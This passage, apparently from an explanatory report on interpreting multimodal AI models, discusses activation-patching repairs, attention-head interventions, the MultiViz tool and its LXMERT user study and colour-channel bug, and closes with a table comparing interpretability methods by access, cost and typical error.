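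Results at different levels can also seem to conflict. Suppose the logit lens shows "haze" at the correct patch, but covering the patch doesn't change the diagnosis. Both findings can be true, because the model may detect the haze and then not use it. Queries alone can't distinguish this from a model that never detected the haze. The developer needs to know which problem it is, because the first is in the later layers and the second is probably in the image encoder.

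### Finding a repair

Access to the internals also lets researchers test whether a model already has the information it needs. Nikankin and colleagues found that the hidden states of image tokens resembled those of equivalent text only in later layers, after the model had already passed information to the question. When they copied the later states back into earlier layers and reran the model, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap between image and text versions.

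The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on recalling facts to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging sentiment. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, which may exaggerate the benefit. They repeated the procedure with text prompts as a control, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. Someone with only query access could measure the gap by sending the same problem as a picture and as text, but couldn't test this explanation for it.

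*Instruction Anchor* reports that strengthening selected attention heads corrected up to about 60% of the failures in which models followed the wrong modality. Blocking 5% of the identified heads made the models much worse at following the instruction but left their general abilities intact. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), blocking attention from the generated words to the video improved the understanding of sound when the audio and video conflicted. The information from the audio was therefore available, but the video had overridden it.

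Researchers judge all these repairs by the model's outputs, so a hospital without the weights can check a vendor's repair. If the vendor claims to have stopped the model from using the letters, the hospital can cover them in past X-rays and see whether the diagnoses still change. The evidence for the routes, heads and circuits described above also consists of changes in probabilities, logits or accuracy, so component-level analysis depends on the choice of score as much as whole-model explanation does.

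### MultiViz

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried to combine both levels in one tool, *MultiViz*. It first shows which parts of each modality matter, using methods such as LIME and Shapley values, and then which parts interact. Next, it takes single features in the network's last layer before the output and shows which parts of the current input activate each one, along with other examples that activate it strongly. Finally, a simple linear model shows how much each feature contributes to the prediction. Someone with only query access could carry out a version of the first two stages, but the last two require activations.

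To find interactions, Liang and colleagues add a gradient method to EMAP and DIME. If *x* is part of the text and *y* part of the image, they compute

∂²*f* / ∂*x* ∂*y*

The mixed second derivative is zero for a purely additive model. The paper also claims that it is nonzero for any model with interactions, but that isn't true of functions made of flat pieces. An example is *f* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), where *x* is 1 for fever and *y* is 1 for haze. The output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1. But the second derivative is zero everywhere except along the crease, where it doesn't exist. Comparing the outputs for the four combinations of *x* and *y* would find the interaction.

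In a user study, people tried to predict the answers of LXMERT to 20 questions about photographs. Each group of three saw one more stage than the last:

| What people saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Importance within each modality | 55.0% |
| And interactions | 65.0% |
| And what activates each feature in this input | 61.7% |
| And other inputs that activate it | 71.7% |
| And each feature's weight in the prediction | 81.7% |

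A larger test of the full tool, with 100 questions, gave 80%. Information from inside the model therefore seems to have helped, especially the other examples. But people predicted answers to the questions that the explanations covered, so the study doesn't show whether they could predict how the model would respond to an edited image, which is what the hospital would want to know about the letters.

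Liang and colleagues also used the tool to find a real error. Two of the five features most active when LXMERT was wrong concerned colour. When blue was either the correct or the predicted answer, the model was right only 5.5% of the time. They then read the source code and found that the preprocessing software swapped the red and blue channels of every image.

The MultiViz paper reports that the method isolated the source of the bug at the prediction stage, not in the perception of the image. The features did point to colour, but the stage was wrong, because the software altered the image before the network received it. Queries could have confirmed the cause, since swapping the channels before sending an image would have cancelled the error, and the answers about blue should then have improved. But someone would have had to suspect colour first, and the features gave a reason to.

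### The methods side by side

The costs below are for one input, except where the method needs many.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Unit explained | Claim supported | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the input | Queries | Two to thousands of queries | Region, phrase or modality | This edit changes the output | Mistaking a reaction to an unnatural input for lost evidence |
| Attention map | Attention weights | One run | Link between two positions | A head gave this position a high weight | Treating weight as contribution |
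| Gradient map | Gradients | One forward and backward pass, or dozens | Pixel, patch or word | The score responds to tiny changes here | Assuming that larger changes have the same effect |
| Logit lens | Hidden states and output matrix | One run | One position in one layer | This hidden state decodes to this word | Assuming that the model uses what can be read |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states | Training on many inputs, then one run | Learned feature | This feature is active | Giving the feature the wrong name |
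| Blocking attention | Control of attention | One run per route and group of layers | Route between positions | The answer depends on this route | Overlooking the effect on other routes |
| Activation patching | Control of activations | Two runs, plus one per component | Head, layer or position | This activation carries a difference between two inputs | Missing components that can replace each other |
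| Circuit analysis | Gradients and control of activations | Many runs on many inputs | Set of components | This set reproduces most of the behaviour | Treating the circuit as the only one |
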